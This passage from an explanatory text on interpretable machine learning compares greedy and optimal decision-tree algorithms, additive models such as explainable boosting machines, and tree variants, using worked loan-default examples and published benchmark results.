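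This division of labour is a problem because data keep changing. When engineers replace cables or dispatchers start to write their notes differently, the model can begin to fail, and someone has to find out why. Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue that this is much harder with a black box. With a separate explanation attached, the engineers would have two models to troubleshoot.

### Trees that were built badly

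Bertsimas and Dunn's argument is about how well a single tree can predict, so it should interest even a bank that is happy with SHAP. Dunn concedes in *Optimal trees for prediction and prescription*, a thesis that Bertsimas supervised, that classical trees typically cannot compete with random forests and boosted trees, and identifies greedy training as a key limitation. The single trees that Breiman graded B for prediction in 2001 were grown by greedy methods.

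Greedy training can miss an accurate small tree. A hypothetical lender has 400 borrowers, half with steady incomes and half with seasonal ones. In each group, half owe payments monthly and half owe them after the harvest. Borrowers whose schedule suits their income repay, and the rest default. A depth-two tree that splits on income and then schedule classifies all 400 correctly.

A greedy method cannot detect this at the top of the tree. Splitting by income or by schedule leaves 50% defaults on both sides, so the Gini index stays at 0.5. If car owners happen to have a default rate of 51% and everyone else 49%, splitting by car ownership lowers the index to 0.4998, so the greedy method chooses that split. Only one more level remains, and whichever feature the method splits on there, the tree will still misclassify nearly half the borrowers.

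People settled for greedy methods because finding the best tree was too hard. Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal classification trees*, argue that this reason no longer holds, since better algorithms and hardware had made mixed-integer optimization about 800 billion times faster in 25 years. They formulate the whole tree as one optimization problem, so the solver chooses the top question together with those below it. Whenever people can find an exact solution to a problem they once solved by a rule of thumb, they should recheck the conclusions they drew from the approximate answers.

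An exact solution also makes a disappointing result easier to diagnose. Rudin, Chen and colleagues point out that if a greedy tree with eight leaves is five points less accurate than a forest, nobody can tell whether eight leaves are too few or the method chose the wrong eight. In their example from Monk 2, a classic test dataset, CART's 16-leaf tree classified 69.4% of test cases correctly, and an optimal tree with nine leaves classified 73.2% correctly. This single example shows only that such a gap can occur. But a certificate of optimality would be useful to the bank even if the optimal tree were no better than CART's, because the bank would know that the search had not caused the poor result.

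The greedy answer may also be nearly as good as the exact one. Across 53 datasets, Bertsimas and Dunn's trees with ordinary splits beat CART by an average of only one to two percentage points on new data. Rudin says that in the 2017 results of Interpretable AI, a company Bertsimas and Dunn co-founded, CART often matched or beat the company's trees. Both accounts could be true, because CART could tie or win on many datasets and still be slightly worse on average.

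### Where the case applies

Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and to models that people need to troubleshoot. Rudin, Chen and colleagues see little need for interpretability in advertising, or when a person can check the result afterwards, as a doctor can when a computer outlines the heart's chambers. Small trees and regressions also need meaningful variables. A model that used only a few pixels of a photograph would be sparse but not enlightening.

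Even with suitable data, an interpretable model takes more work. Analysts and experts have to agree on what would make it readable, and the analysts then have to solve a harder optimization problem. Rudin admits that many organizations have nobody trained to do this. She thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high, because a flawed model would be worse.

Bertsimas and Dunn describe their method as practical for datasets with thousands of cases, which would cover the bank's 1,000 loans but not a national lender's millions. Their larger average gain over CART, three to five points, comes from trees with oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of several variables. A loan officer can easily check whether debts exceed 40% of income, but it is harder to judge whether 0.7 times the debt percentage plus 12 times the number of missed payments should exceed 35. Some of that extra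 accuracy therefore requires a less readable tree.

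## The case for additive models and other compromises

The additive model that won Rudin's team a prize is a compromise between a small tree and a large ensemble. With such a model, the bank could use all 20 facts about a borrower, as the forest does, and still plot the effect of each one. Other researchers keep the tree but put stronger predictors in its leaves, or shrink the ensemble until a person can read it.

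### Training one variable at a time

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced a popular additive model called the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a starting score, $f_j$ is the curve for variable $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a table for a selected pair of variables. The function $g$ puts the prediction on a scale where effects can be added.

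*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the training steps. The algorithm sorts each variable's values into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. It fits a small tree that splits only on the first variable, scales down the tree's predictions, and adds them to that variable's bins. Then it fits a small tree on the second variable to the remaining errors, and so on. After the last variable, it returns to the first for another round.

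Suppose the bank uses squared error, as in the earlier boosting example, and again starts every borrower at 0.20. The first tree splits on debts at 40% of income. The average residual is 0.20 for the 300 borrowers above that line and about −0.086 for the 700 below it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the algorithm adds 0.002 to every debt bin above 40% and subtracts about 0.0009 from every bin below. The next tree splits only on missed payments. Later debt trees may split at 30% or 55%, and the small steps add up to a detailed curve.

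For the best results, the developers recommend 5,000 rounds. With 20 variables that means 100,000 small trees, 200 times as many as in the bank's forest. Nobody has to read them, because the 5,000 trees for debts add up to one curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. The forest's trees do not add up to one curve per variable because each tree mixes several variables. The small steps also help when two variables carry similar information, since a large first step would attribute the whole shared effect to whichever variable came first.

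After fitting the curves, a procedure called FAST adds the pairs of variables that most reduce the remaining error. For the lender whose borrowers repay when the payment schedule suits their income, both separate curves would be flat, but a four-cell table of schedule and income would classify all 400 borrowers correctly. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, argues that FAST can overlook pairs whose members have little effect separately. FAST should find the lender's pair, because the flat curves leave all the error for the pair to remove. The concern has some support on harder data. Krishnamoorthy's own method, which scores pairs regardless of their separate effects, beat EBM on datasets with strong pairs and weak separate effects, although EBM was slightly ahead across all 40 datasets.

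### A prediction as a sum

For a yes-or-no outcome, the effects add up in log-odds, a scale on which zero means an even chance. Our applicant's prediction might look like this, if she has held her job for three years and her oldest account is four years old:

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −1.4 |
| Debt payments: 45% of income | +0.8 |
| Missed payments: one | +1.1 |
| Time in job: three years | −0.3 |
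| Oldest account: four years | +0.1 |
| High debts together with a missed payment | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.6 |

This example sets the other effects to zero to keep the table short. The total converts to a default probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 65%. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, the bank looks up the entries for no missed payment. If these are −0.2 on the curve and −0.1 in the pair table, the total falls to −1.1, a 25% chance of default.

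The rows resemble SHAP values, but they come directly from the model's own arithmetic, so the bank needs no second method to produce them. The combination of high debts and a missed payment also has its own row, whereas SHAP split their joint effect equally between the two variables.

### What the curves show and leave out

The four-leaf tree treats debts of 41% and 90% of income alike but separates 39% from 41%. The additive model's debt curve might rise slowly up to 35%, climb steeply to 50% and then level off, and a loan officer could compare that shape with experience. The tree also ignores missed payments among borrowers with moderate debts. The bank cannot tell from the tree whether missed payments make no difference in that group or there was no room for another question. The additive model has a curve for missed payments that applies to every borrower.

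Rudin and colleagues write in their survey of interpretable machine learning that additive models have been particularly successful on large sets of medical records, which contain many continuous variables such as age. People can also correct a curve after training. In the pneumonia case, a hospital with an additive model could have seen the misleading drop in risk for patients with asthma and removed it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate model first and then letting an expert remove or add terms, even though this loses some accuracy.

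Using an additive model seems to sacrifice little predictive performance. EBM beat random forests on all five datasets in *InterpretML*, although this was the developers' own test and every method used its default settings. But in the developers' 2021 paper, a boosted-tree program did better than the standard EBM in more than half of the experiments. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, EBM ranked first among interpretable methods for regression and led slightly for classification.

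An EBM cannot represent an effect that depends on three variables together. If missed payments were a bad sign only for borrowers with both high debts and a new job, a tree of depth three could express this exactly, but an EBM could only approximate it with pairs. The model is also too large to keep in mind. Twenty curves with 32 bins each contain 640 numbers, and one pair table at the same resolution adds 1,024 more. A loan officer could work out one applicant's total on paper, but could not list every route to approval, as they could with the four-leaf tree. In Lipton's terms, the EBM is still decomposable, because each curve has a meaning, but it is much less simulatable than the tree.

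Correlated variables weaken even the decomposability of additive models. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depended directly on three variables. They swapped one of the three for a closely related variable and refitted the model. The average error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, so two quite different explanations fit the data almost equally well. Their curves came from neural networks, but the same problem can arise with an EBM. The bank's debt curve could change a good deal if the model also included total debt. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

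### A linear model in each leaf

A *model tree* splits cases like an ordinary decision tree, but each leaf holds a weighted sum instead of a fixed prediction. The bank's sum might depend mostly on missed payments for borrowers with high debts, and mostly on time in the job for the others. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (Roselli and Frank, 2025) uses mixed-integer optimization to choose the splits and weights together, in trees with no more than four leaves.

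Across 25 classification datasets, the model trees averaged 78.9% accuracy on test data. Optimal trees with the same depth limit but a fixed prediction in each leaf averaged 68.2%. CART averaged 79.9%, but its trees had about 37 leaves on average, compared with fewer than three for the model trees. Random forests generally did best. The solver had an hour for each problem and almost always ran out of time when the tree had more than one split, so most of the larger trees were not proven optimal.

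Counting leaves understates the complexity of model trees. On a chess dataset with 37 variables, the model trees were right 96.6% of the time and the trees with fixed predictions 68.1%. But most of those model trees had just one leaf, so they were ordinary linear models with no splits. Roselli and Frank put no limit on the number of variables in a leaf. The path to a leaf is still simulatable, but the sum in the leaf may only be decomposable unless it uses few variables. Oblique splits instead make the path harder to follow.

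### A shallow tree with stronger models in its leaves

A tree with good overall accuracy can still have an inaccurate leaf. The loan tree classifies 86% of past borrowers correctly, but only 56 of 100 in the leaf for borrowers with moderate debts and a new job. An applicant refused there gets a clear reason, but the prediction behind it is only slightly better than chance.

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, use mixed-integer optimization to build decision trees whose least accurate leaf is as accurate as possible. The trees have a depth of at most four and at least 50 training cases in each leaf. They then train a separate XGBoost model on the cases in each leaf to make the final prediction. On a benchmark of medium-sized datasets, the least accurate leaf of their shallow trees was on average about seven points more accurate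 than CART's. The combined model was about one point less accurate than XGBoost trained on all the data.

Some leaves still predict poorly. One leaf of a tree for the COMPAS data predicts that defendants under 23 with no more than three prior counts will reoffend, but 40% of such defendants in the test data did not.

The shallow tree is simulatable, but the XGBoost models make the decisions, and the tree agreed with them in only 62.3% of cases. Our applicant could follow a path marked "repay" and still be refused, and the bank would need a post-hoc explanation to tell her why. The journal version, *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, calls the combination a partially interpretable model. As with the small tree that imitated the forest, the bank can easily spot disagreements between the tree and the XGBoost models, but it can't be sure that they agree for the same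 reasons.

### Three trees that vote

Blanco, Japón and colleagues (2022), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Optimal Classification Forests*, keep the vote of a random forest but use only three trees, each at most two levels deep. The solver builds all three together to minimize the vote's mistakes, rather than relying on chance to make the trees' mistakes differ. One tree's mistake about a borrower therefore doesn't count if the other two trees are right.

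On ten small datasets, the three-tree forests averaged 80.2% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a single optimal tree of depth three and 80.3% for a random forest of 500 trees. The comparison with the random forest favors the three-tree forests, because Blanco and colleagues also limited the 500 trees to depth two and grew each on only 75 cases. They trained the three-tree forests on 75 cases at a time too, to keep the problem manageable, but the solver still failed to prove most solutions optimal within an hour.

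One case study used records of 480 mortgage applicants. A single optimal tree was right about 78% of the time and a three-tree forest about 82%, a difference of roughly five people in a test set of 120. The forest, which decides by majority vote, also gave applicants more ways to qualify. In one example, one tree rejects an applicant for a low income, but the other two approve the loan, one because a co-applicant earns enough and the other because of a good credit history, so the applicant gets it. The single tree would approve the same person only for an urban property.

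This forest remains simulatable, since a loan officer has to answer at most six questions and count three votes. It is less decomposable than one tree, because the solver may include a tree mainly to correct the other two trees' mistakes, and that tree's rules may make little sense on their own.

### A forest rewritten as one tree

Rudin's first premise was that an explanation that agreed perfectly with the model would be the model. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) construct such an explanation by finding the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction as a given forest for every possible input, including those that never occur in the data.

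The thresholds in the forest divide all possible applicants into boxes. Everybody in a box gives the same answers in every tree and therefore gets the same vote. The new tree only has to separate boxes with different votes. If every box in a region $R$ has the same vote, the required depth $\Phi(R)$ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm tries each way of cutting the region into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and takes the best:

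$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \bigl[\,1 + \max\{\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2)\}\,\bigr].$$

The algorithm stores the result for each region so that it never solves the same one twice. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and even checking that a tree matches a forest is NP-hard. Twenty variables with ten thresholds each would produce more than $10^{20}$ boxes.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of only ten trees, each with a depth of at most three. The table gives the average number of leaves for four of their six datasets and for all six together.

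| Dataset | Whole forest | Identical tree of least depth | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| FICO credit | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| All six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 |

The identical tree therefore had about 11 times as many leaves as the forest on average. When the algorithm minimized the number of leaves instead of the depth, the average fell to 227.1, still more than four times the forest's total. A person can simulate one applicant's decision by following a single path through such a tree (the average depth was 9.3 in the least-depth version), but usually can't simulate the whole model, because hundreds of leaves are hard to check. The bank still gains a form of algorithmic transparency, because it has a proof that the tree and the forest always agree.

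Many of the leaves cover combinations that no training case has, and some are impossible, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues prune every split that has no training cases on one side. Average accuracy on test data was 80.3% for the pruned tree and 80.4% for the forest, but the two may disagree about an unusual applicant. On the FICO data, the pruned tree matched the forest's accuracy of 69.7% with about 16 leaves. A bank with a tree that small might have been able to search for a 16-leaf tree directly, without growing the forest first.

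## How the best small tree is found

A direct search for a small tree compares whole trees, whereas a greedy method compares single questions. Suppose a dataset has 100 cases and three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. The outcome is "yes" when a case has A or B but not both. Each combination of A and B occurs in 25 cases, and C matches the outcome in 15 of those 25.

| A | B | Outcome | Cases | Cases with C |
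|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 25 | 10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 25 | 15 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25 | 15 |
| No | No | No | 25 | 10 |

Suppose 100 cases, half with the outcome "yes" and half "no", are described by three yes/no features, A, B and C. Splitting on A or B alone leaves 25 cases of each outcome on both sides. Splitting on C puts 30 "yes" and 20 "no" outcomes on one side and the reverse on the other, which lowers the Gini index from 0.5 to 0.48. CART is greedy, so it splits on C first and gets 60 of the 100 cases right. Adding A or B at the second level still leaves every group divided 60 to 40, so accuracy stays at 60%. The best tree of depth two splits on A and then, on both sides, on B, and it gets all 100 cases right with four leaves. CART could also reach 100% with a third level if it kept splitting when no split seemed to help, but its tree would have eight leaves and an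 unnecessary first split on C.

With three features, a computer could try every tree. With 50, there are 50 choices for the top question and 49 for each of the two below it, which makes 50 × 49² = 120,050 full trees of depth two. Depth three adds four more questions with 48 choices each, for about 6.4 × 10¹¹ trees, and depth four brings the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. A computer that checked a million trees a second would finish depth two almost at once, depth three in a week, and depth four in about 480 billion years.

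Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. Their proof concerns trees that classify every case correctly with the fewest questions on average, but Demirović, Lukina and colleagues write in *MurTree* (2022) that it adapts easily to maximizing accuracy within a depth limit. Even so, some methods are fast on many real datasets, and they have improved greatly since 2017.

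### The tree as one optimization problem

Bertsimas and Dunn's model of the whole tree handles numerical variables. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos, 2021) presents a version for yes-or-no features, which is easier to follow, as a comparison for its own model. This version starts from an empty template with a fixed depth, and the solver fills in the unknowns.

| Unknown | Meaning |
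|---|---|
| $a_{mf}$ | 1 if the question at position $m$ is about feature $f$, otherwise 0 |
| $v_m$ | The threshold at position $m$ |
| $d_m$ | 1 if position $m$ asks a question at all, otherwise 0 |
| $z_{in}$ | 1 if case $i$ ends in leaf $n$, otherwise 0 |
| $w_{nk}$ | 1 if leaf $n$ predicts outcome $k$, otherwise 0 |
| $L_n$ | The number of mistakes in leaf $n$ |

The first constraints define a legal tree:

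$$\sum_f a_{mf} = d_m, \qquad 0 \le v_m \le d_m, \qquad d_m \le d_{\text{parent}(m)}.$$

Each position in the tree tests at most one feature. A position that tests none has a threshold of zero, and a position can test a feature only if the position above it does.

The next constraints route the cases. Every case must end in exactly one leaf, so $\sum_n z_{in} = 1$. A case goes left if its answer is below the threshold and right otherwise. With answers coded as 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1, "no" goes left and "yes" goes right. If the path to leaf $n$ turns right at question $m$, the model requires

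$$\sum_f a_{mf}x_{if} \ge v_m - (1 - z_{in}),$$

and if the path turns left,

$$\sum_f a_{mf}x_{if} \le v_m - 1 + 2(1 - z_{in}).$$

The sum equals the answer to the question for case $i$. If a case has A and the tree's top question is about A, the answer and the threshold are both 1. Putting this case in a leaf on the left makes $z_{in} = 1$, and the second constraint becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false. For a left-hand leaf where the case does not end, $z_{in} = 0$ and the constraint becomes 1 ≤ 2, which is true and so has no effect.

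The model then counts mistakes. Let $N_n$ be the number of cases in leaf $n$, and $N_{nk}$ the number of those with outcome $k$. For every outcome,

$$L_n \ge N_n - N_{nk} - M(1 - w_{nk}),$$

where $M$ is the size of the dataset, here 100. If the leaf predicts $k$, the last term vanishes and $L_n$ must be at least the number of cases with a different outcome. If it does not predict $k$, the constraint subtracts 100 and has no effect. One more constraint gives each occupied leaf exactly one prediction.

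The objective is to minimize

$$\frac{1}{\hat L}\sum_n L_n + \alpha \sum_m d_m,$$

where $\hat L$ is the number of mistakes that a single leaf would make and $\alpha$ is the penalty per split. In the example $\hat L$ is 50, so a single leaf costs 1. The tree that asks only about C makes 40 mistakes and costs 0.8 + α. The perfect tree has three questions and costs 3α, which makes it the best choice for any penalty below one third. Above that, the single leaf is best. The greedy method's first choice, C alone, is not optimal at any penalty.

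### Branch and bound

A solver first lets the yes-or-no unknowns take fractional values, so the top question may be, for example, half about A and half about B. This easier problem, called the *relaxation*, is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Every real tree is still a possible solution to the relaxation, so the relaxation's best value is a bound that no real tree can beat.

The solver then picks an unknown that came out as a fraction, such as whether the top question is about A. It *branches* by creating one subproblem in which the answer is yes and another in which it is no, and solves the relaxation of each. It also keeps the best real tree found so far. If a subproblem's bound is no better than that tree's value, the solver can discard the subproblem and all the trees in it without examining them. When no subproblems are left, the best tree found is optimal, and the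 bounds provide its certificate. If time runs out first, the difference between the tree's value and the best remaining bound is the *optimality gap*, which limits how much better any other tree could be. Solvers use the same procedure for sparse regression.

Proving that a tree is optimal often takes longer than finding it. On a small dataset about wine, Bertsimas and Dunn found that their solver took 270 seconds to find the best tree and another 1,360 to prove it optimal. They therefore used *warm starts*, giving the solver a good tree at the beginning, such as one grown by CART, so that it could discard subproblems immediately. With a warm start, finding the best tree took 105 seconds and proving it optimal took 230.

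According to van der Linden and colleagues, Bertsimas and Dunn's method failed to converge to an optimal tree on datasets of more than about 100 cases or for trees deeper than two levels. So when Bertsimas and Dunn called the method practical for thousands of cases, they meant that it could find a good tree within the time limit, usually without proving it optimal.

### Why the first bounds were weak

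The number $M$ in the constraint on mistakes caused much of the difficulty. Suppose the relaxation puts all 100 cases in one leaf, asks no questions, and lets the leaf predict half "yes" and half "no". For both outcomes the constraint becomes

$$L_n \ge 100 - 50 - 100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

The relaxation therefore has a solution with no questions and no mistakes, which gives a lower bound of zero. Every real tree has an objective value above zero unless questions carry no penalty, so the solver can't use this bound to discard any candidates. It has to fix many unknowns, one after another, before the bounds start to rise.

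Constraints like this are called *big-M* constraints, after the large number that switches them off. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees* (2020), an early version of Aghaei's paper, notes that they are known to produce weak relaxations.

Aghaei and colleagues replaced them with a model based on flow through a network. They add a source above the tree and a sink below it. Each case can send one unit from the source to the sink, but only if the tree classifies it correctly. Let $u$ stand for the amount that case $i$ sends along a connection. Then, at each question $m$ and leaf $n$,

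$$u^i_{m,\text{left}} \le \sum_{f:\,x_{if}=0} a_{mf}, \qquad u^i_{m,\text{right}} \le \sum_{f:\,x_{if}=1} a_{mf}, \qquad u^i_{n,\text{sink}} \le w_{n,y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome. The first two constraints let a case go left only if it answers "no" to the question and right only if it answers "yes". The last lets it leave a leaf only if the leaf predicts its outcome. Whatever flows into a question must also flow out, and the solver maximizes the total that reaches the sink, which is the number of correct predictions.

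A leaf that predicts half "yes" and half "no" now lets through half a unit per case, so 100 cases count as 50 correct predictions instead of 100. Fractional questions can still let the relaxation score better than any real tree, but Aghaei and colleagues prove that their relaxation is tighter than the 2017 one. It is also tighter than the relaxation in Verwer and Zhang's 2019 formulation, which used far fewer unknowns. Each of those relaxations was quicker to solve, but the bounds were weaker, so the solver had to work through more subproblems.

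### Learning from one misclassified case

The flow model has about as many unknowns as the 2017 model, because it still tracks every case through every position. Aghaei and colleagues reduce the work with *Benders decomposition*, a method from the 1960s that separates a problem into a main part and many easy parts. The main part contains only the questions and the predictions. Once the solver has chosen those, each case has only one route through the tree, which a short program can follow.

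At first the main problem may count every case as correct. The program then checks the cases against the proposed tree, and for each case that the tree gets wrong, it adds a constraint. Suppose the solver proposes the greedy tree, which asks about C and then about A. A case with A but neither B nor C has the outcome "yes", but it lands in a leaf that predicts "no". If $g$ is 1 when the main problem counts this case as correct, the new constraint is

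$$g \le w_{\text{leaf, yes}} + a_{\text{top},A} + a_{\text{second},B} + a_{\text{second},C}.$$

To classify this case correctly, a tree must predict "yes" at that leaf, use A for the top question, or use B or C for the second question on the case's path. Any other change leaves the case in the same leaf with the same wrong prediction. This constraint applies to all trees, so a single mistake rules out many of them. Aghaei and colleagues prove that the constraints their procedure generates cannot be made tighter, and the procedure needs only about as many steps as the tree has levels.

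Aghaei and colleagues tested the new method on 12 datasets with 47 to 3,196 cases each. They used five random splits of each dataset and tree depths from two to five, which gave 240 problems, each with a one-hour time limit. The earlier formulations solved 122 problems within the hour. The new method solved as many within 116 seconds, 31 times as fast. The researchers had to program the 2017 model themselves because its code was not public, so the original may have been somewhat faster or slower.

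The same experiment included a local search that Bertsimas and Dunn developed later, which repeatedly improves parts of a tree until it can find no further improvement. It takes seconds but cannot prove that its tree is optimal. The flow method certified an optimal tree in 143 of the 240 problems. The local search had found an equally good tree in 117 of those but not in the other 26, and nobody could have identified those 26 without the exact method. An unfinished exact search is not clearly preferable to a good approximate one. Across all 240 problems, including those that the flow method failed to finish, its tree was better than the local search's in 61, worse in 41 and equally good in 138.

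### Solving the two sides separately

The methods that overtook general solvers use the fact that the two sides of a tree can be optimized separately. Once the top question is chosen, the cases on each side are fixed, so the best subtree on the left does not depend on the subtree on the right. Nijssen and Fromont used this idea in their DL8 algorithm in 2007, ten years before Bertsimas and Dunn's paper.

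Let $V_d(S)$ be the lowest cost of a tree of depth at most $d$ for a group of cases $S$, and let $E(S)$ be the number of mistakes if the group becomes a single leaf. Then $V_0(S) = E(S)$, and for greater depths

$$V_d(S) = \min\Bigl\{E(S),\; \alpha + \min_f\bigl[V_{d-1}(S_{f=\text{no}}) + V_{d-1}(S_{f=\text{yes}})\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

with the penalty $\alpha$ now measured in mistakes. The algorithm either stops and makes a leaf, or tries each feature and adds up the best results for the two sides. Solving a problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones in this way is called *dynamic programming*.

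With no penalty, a greedy method that looked only one question ahead would count 50 mistakes for A, 50 for B and 40 for C among the 100 cases, and choose C. The recursion counts the mistakes left after the best second questions, which are 0 for A, 0 for B and 40 for C.

Because the two sides of a split are independent, the algorithm can search each side separately instead of checking every combination of left and right subtrees. The number of possibilities is therefore the sum of those on each side, not their product. With 50 features, the algorithm scores far fewer questions at the lowest level than there are possible trees.

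| Depth | Full trees | Lowest-level questions to score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120,050 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 470,400 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 44 million |

The algorithm can save further work by *caching* (storing) its results. The cases that have both A and B form the same group whether the tree tests for A or B first. A group defined by three conditions can be reached in six orders, but the algorithm needs to solve it only once. Caching takes more memory as trees get deeper because the stored groups multiply.

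Bounds let the algorithm skip many of the remaining trees. If the bank counts each extra leaf as equal to ten mistakes, splitting a leaf with eight mistakes cannot help, because even a perfect split would remove only eight. If the left side of a candidate tree already has more mistakes than the best complete tree found so far, the algorithm can skip the right side. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) combined such bounds with a fast way of storing yes-or-no data and called the result the first practical algorithm for optimal trees on binary variables. Its successor, GOSDT, extended the approach to other objectives.

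Demirović and colleagues added a bound based on the similarity between groups of cases. Suppose the best subtree of a given size makes 30 mistakes on one group, and a second group contains all but four of the same cases, plus some new ones. Any subtree of that size must make at least 26 mistakes on the second group, because leaving out four cases removes at most four mistakes and adding cases never removes any. If 26 is already too many, the algorithm can skip searching the second group.

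Their program, MurTree, also has a shortcut for the bottom two levels, where most of the computation happens. It goes through the data once, counts how many cases of each outcome have each feature and each pair of features, and calculates the rest from those counts. In the example, 50 cases have the outcome "yes". Of those, 25 have A, 25 have B and none has both, so 25 have A alone, 25 have B alone and none has neither. The same sums for the "no" outcomes give 25 cases with both features and 25 with neither. The tree with A and B therefore makes no mistakes, which the program can calculate without sending any cases through it.

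With STreeD, released in 2023, van der Linden's group worked out more generally for which objectives and constraints the recursion remains valid. Van der Linden and colleagues report that such programs can now handle hundreds of thousands of cases, while the first exact methods could handle a few hundred. ConTree, from 2025, works directly on numerical variables, so the analyst no longer has to choose a few thresholds in advance.

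Another option is to give up the proof that the tree is optimal. SPLIT, also from 2025, searches exhaustively over the top levels of the tree and mostly relies on greedy choices below them. For the 100 cases, it is enough to try each feature at the top and complete each tree greedily. With A at the top, the greedy method splits both sides on B, which separates the outcomes perfectly, and the result is the optimal tree. This compromise works well when the serious greedy mistakes happen near the top, but it cannot rule them out lower down.

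### Building with whole subtrees

Dynamic programming has also changed the mathematical formulations. A model can have one unknown for each possible path or subtree, which gives much better bounds than using unknowns for single questions. There may be millions of these unknowns, so *column generation* starts with a few and repeatedly searches for an omitted one that would improve the solution. When none exists, the current solution to the relaxation is optimal.

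But the best solution to the relaxation may still be a mixture of several trees. Tu and Fan (2026), in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees*, point out that earlier versions of column generation could therefore finish without proving any particular tree optimal. Their model divides the template into overlapping clusters. Each cluster contains two neighboring leaves and all the questions above them, and the model has one unknown for each way of filling in a cluster. Clusters that share a question must fill it in the same way. Tu and Fan prove that with these rules, mixing trees never gives a better value than the best single tree, so an ordinary linear program finds the optimum without branching.

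The number of unknowns in this model grows exponentially with depth but does not depend on the number of cases. A depth-three model with 100 features starts with four million unknowns. Many of them differ only in their lowest questions, and using the recursion to choose those questions in advance cuts the number to 40,000. The clusters form a chain, and merging the cluster at each end into its neighbor then halves the number to 20,000. Neither step changes the objective value of the best tree.

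*Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (Hu, Chen and Allen, 2026) also combines the two approaches. Its program always keeps a complete tree, uses dynamic programming to look for a better replacement for part of it, and stops when no replacement helps. The tree never gets worse during the search, and a user who interrupts the program still gets a usable one.

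### Runtimes and certificates

Tu and Fan ran their programs and several others on the same computer, using 11 public datasets with 1,372 to 786,363 cases and 27 to 315 yes-or-no features. Each run had a ten-minute limit. The table shows for how many of the 11 datasets each program proved its tree optimal when there was no penalty for splits.

| Program | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
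| Flow formulation with Benders decomposition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GOSDT | 11 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| MurTree | 11 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| STreeD | 11 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Tu and Fan's column generation | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| *Average seconds, STreeD* | 2.2 | 4.8 | 134 | 381 |
| *Average seconds, Tu and Fan's column generation* | 0.07 | 0.4 | 21 | 161 |

The averages include runs that stopped at the time limit, so they understate how long it takes to certify a tree at depth five. A small penalty shortens the search because it lets the programs discard more splits. With a penalty equal to 1% of the cases, STreeD's average at depth five fell to 283 seconds and it certified seven trees instead of five.

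The flow formulation did much worse here than in the tests by Aghaei and colleagues, where the largest dataset had 3,196 cases. It needs a new set of unknowns for every case, so the problem becomes too large to solve on big datasets. For a bank with 1,000 loans and a tree of depth two or three, several programs would probably produce a certificate within seconds.

The gap between STreeD and the new column generation is partly due to hardware. Tu and Fan's program used a GPU on 40 of the 44 problems at depths four and five, including those with a penalty. A related version of their method, run on eight CPU cores, certified 29 of the 44, fewer than STreeD's 33.

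On real training data, the trees certified as optimal misclassified 24.7% of cases on average at depth two, compared with 26.0% for CART's greedily grown trees. At depth three the figures were 21.9% and 23.5%. The loss from greedy growth is usually much smaller than in the 100 artificial cases, and lower error on training data does not guarantee lower error on new cases.

### Rules that connect the branches

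Dynamic programming is fast because it can optimize the two sides of a tree independently. Some requirements a bank might have would make the sides depend on each other. Suppose the bank wants the approval rates of men and women to differ by at most five percentage points. The left side of the tree may favor men by ten points if the right side makes up for it, so the best left side depends on the right. A dynamic program would have to store many versions of each subtree, one for each difference in approval rates that might be useful.

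In a mixed-integer model, the analyst only has to add a constraint:

$$\left|\frac{\text{men approved}}{\text{all men}} - \frac{\text{women approved}}{\text{all women}}\right| \le 0.05.$$

Aghaei and colleagues give constraints for several definitions of fairness, including equal false-alarm rates across groups among people who would not have reoffended. Other constraints limit the number of features in the whole tree or guarantee that it detects a minimum share of important cases, such as cancers. Their solver can also maximize accuracy for the outcome the tree predicts worst. Most of these versions must track both misclassified and correctly classified cases, which makes the optimization models larger.

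Unusual objectives cause a similar problem. When defaults are rare, a bank may prefer to maximize the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of defaults that the tree predicts, $FP$ the number of good borrowers it wrongly expects to default, and $FN$ the number of defaults it misses. The four-leaf loan tree predicts 140 of the 200 defaults and raises 80 false alarms, so its score is 280 / 420, or about 0.67.

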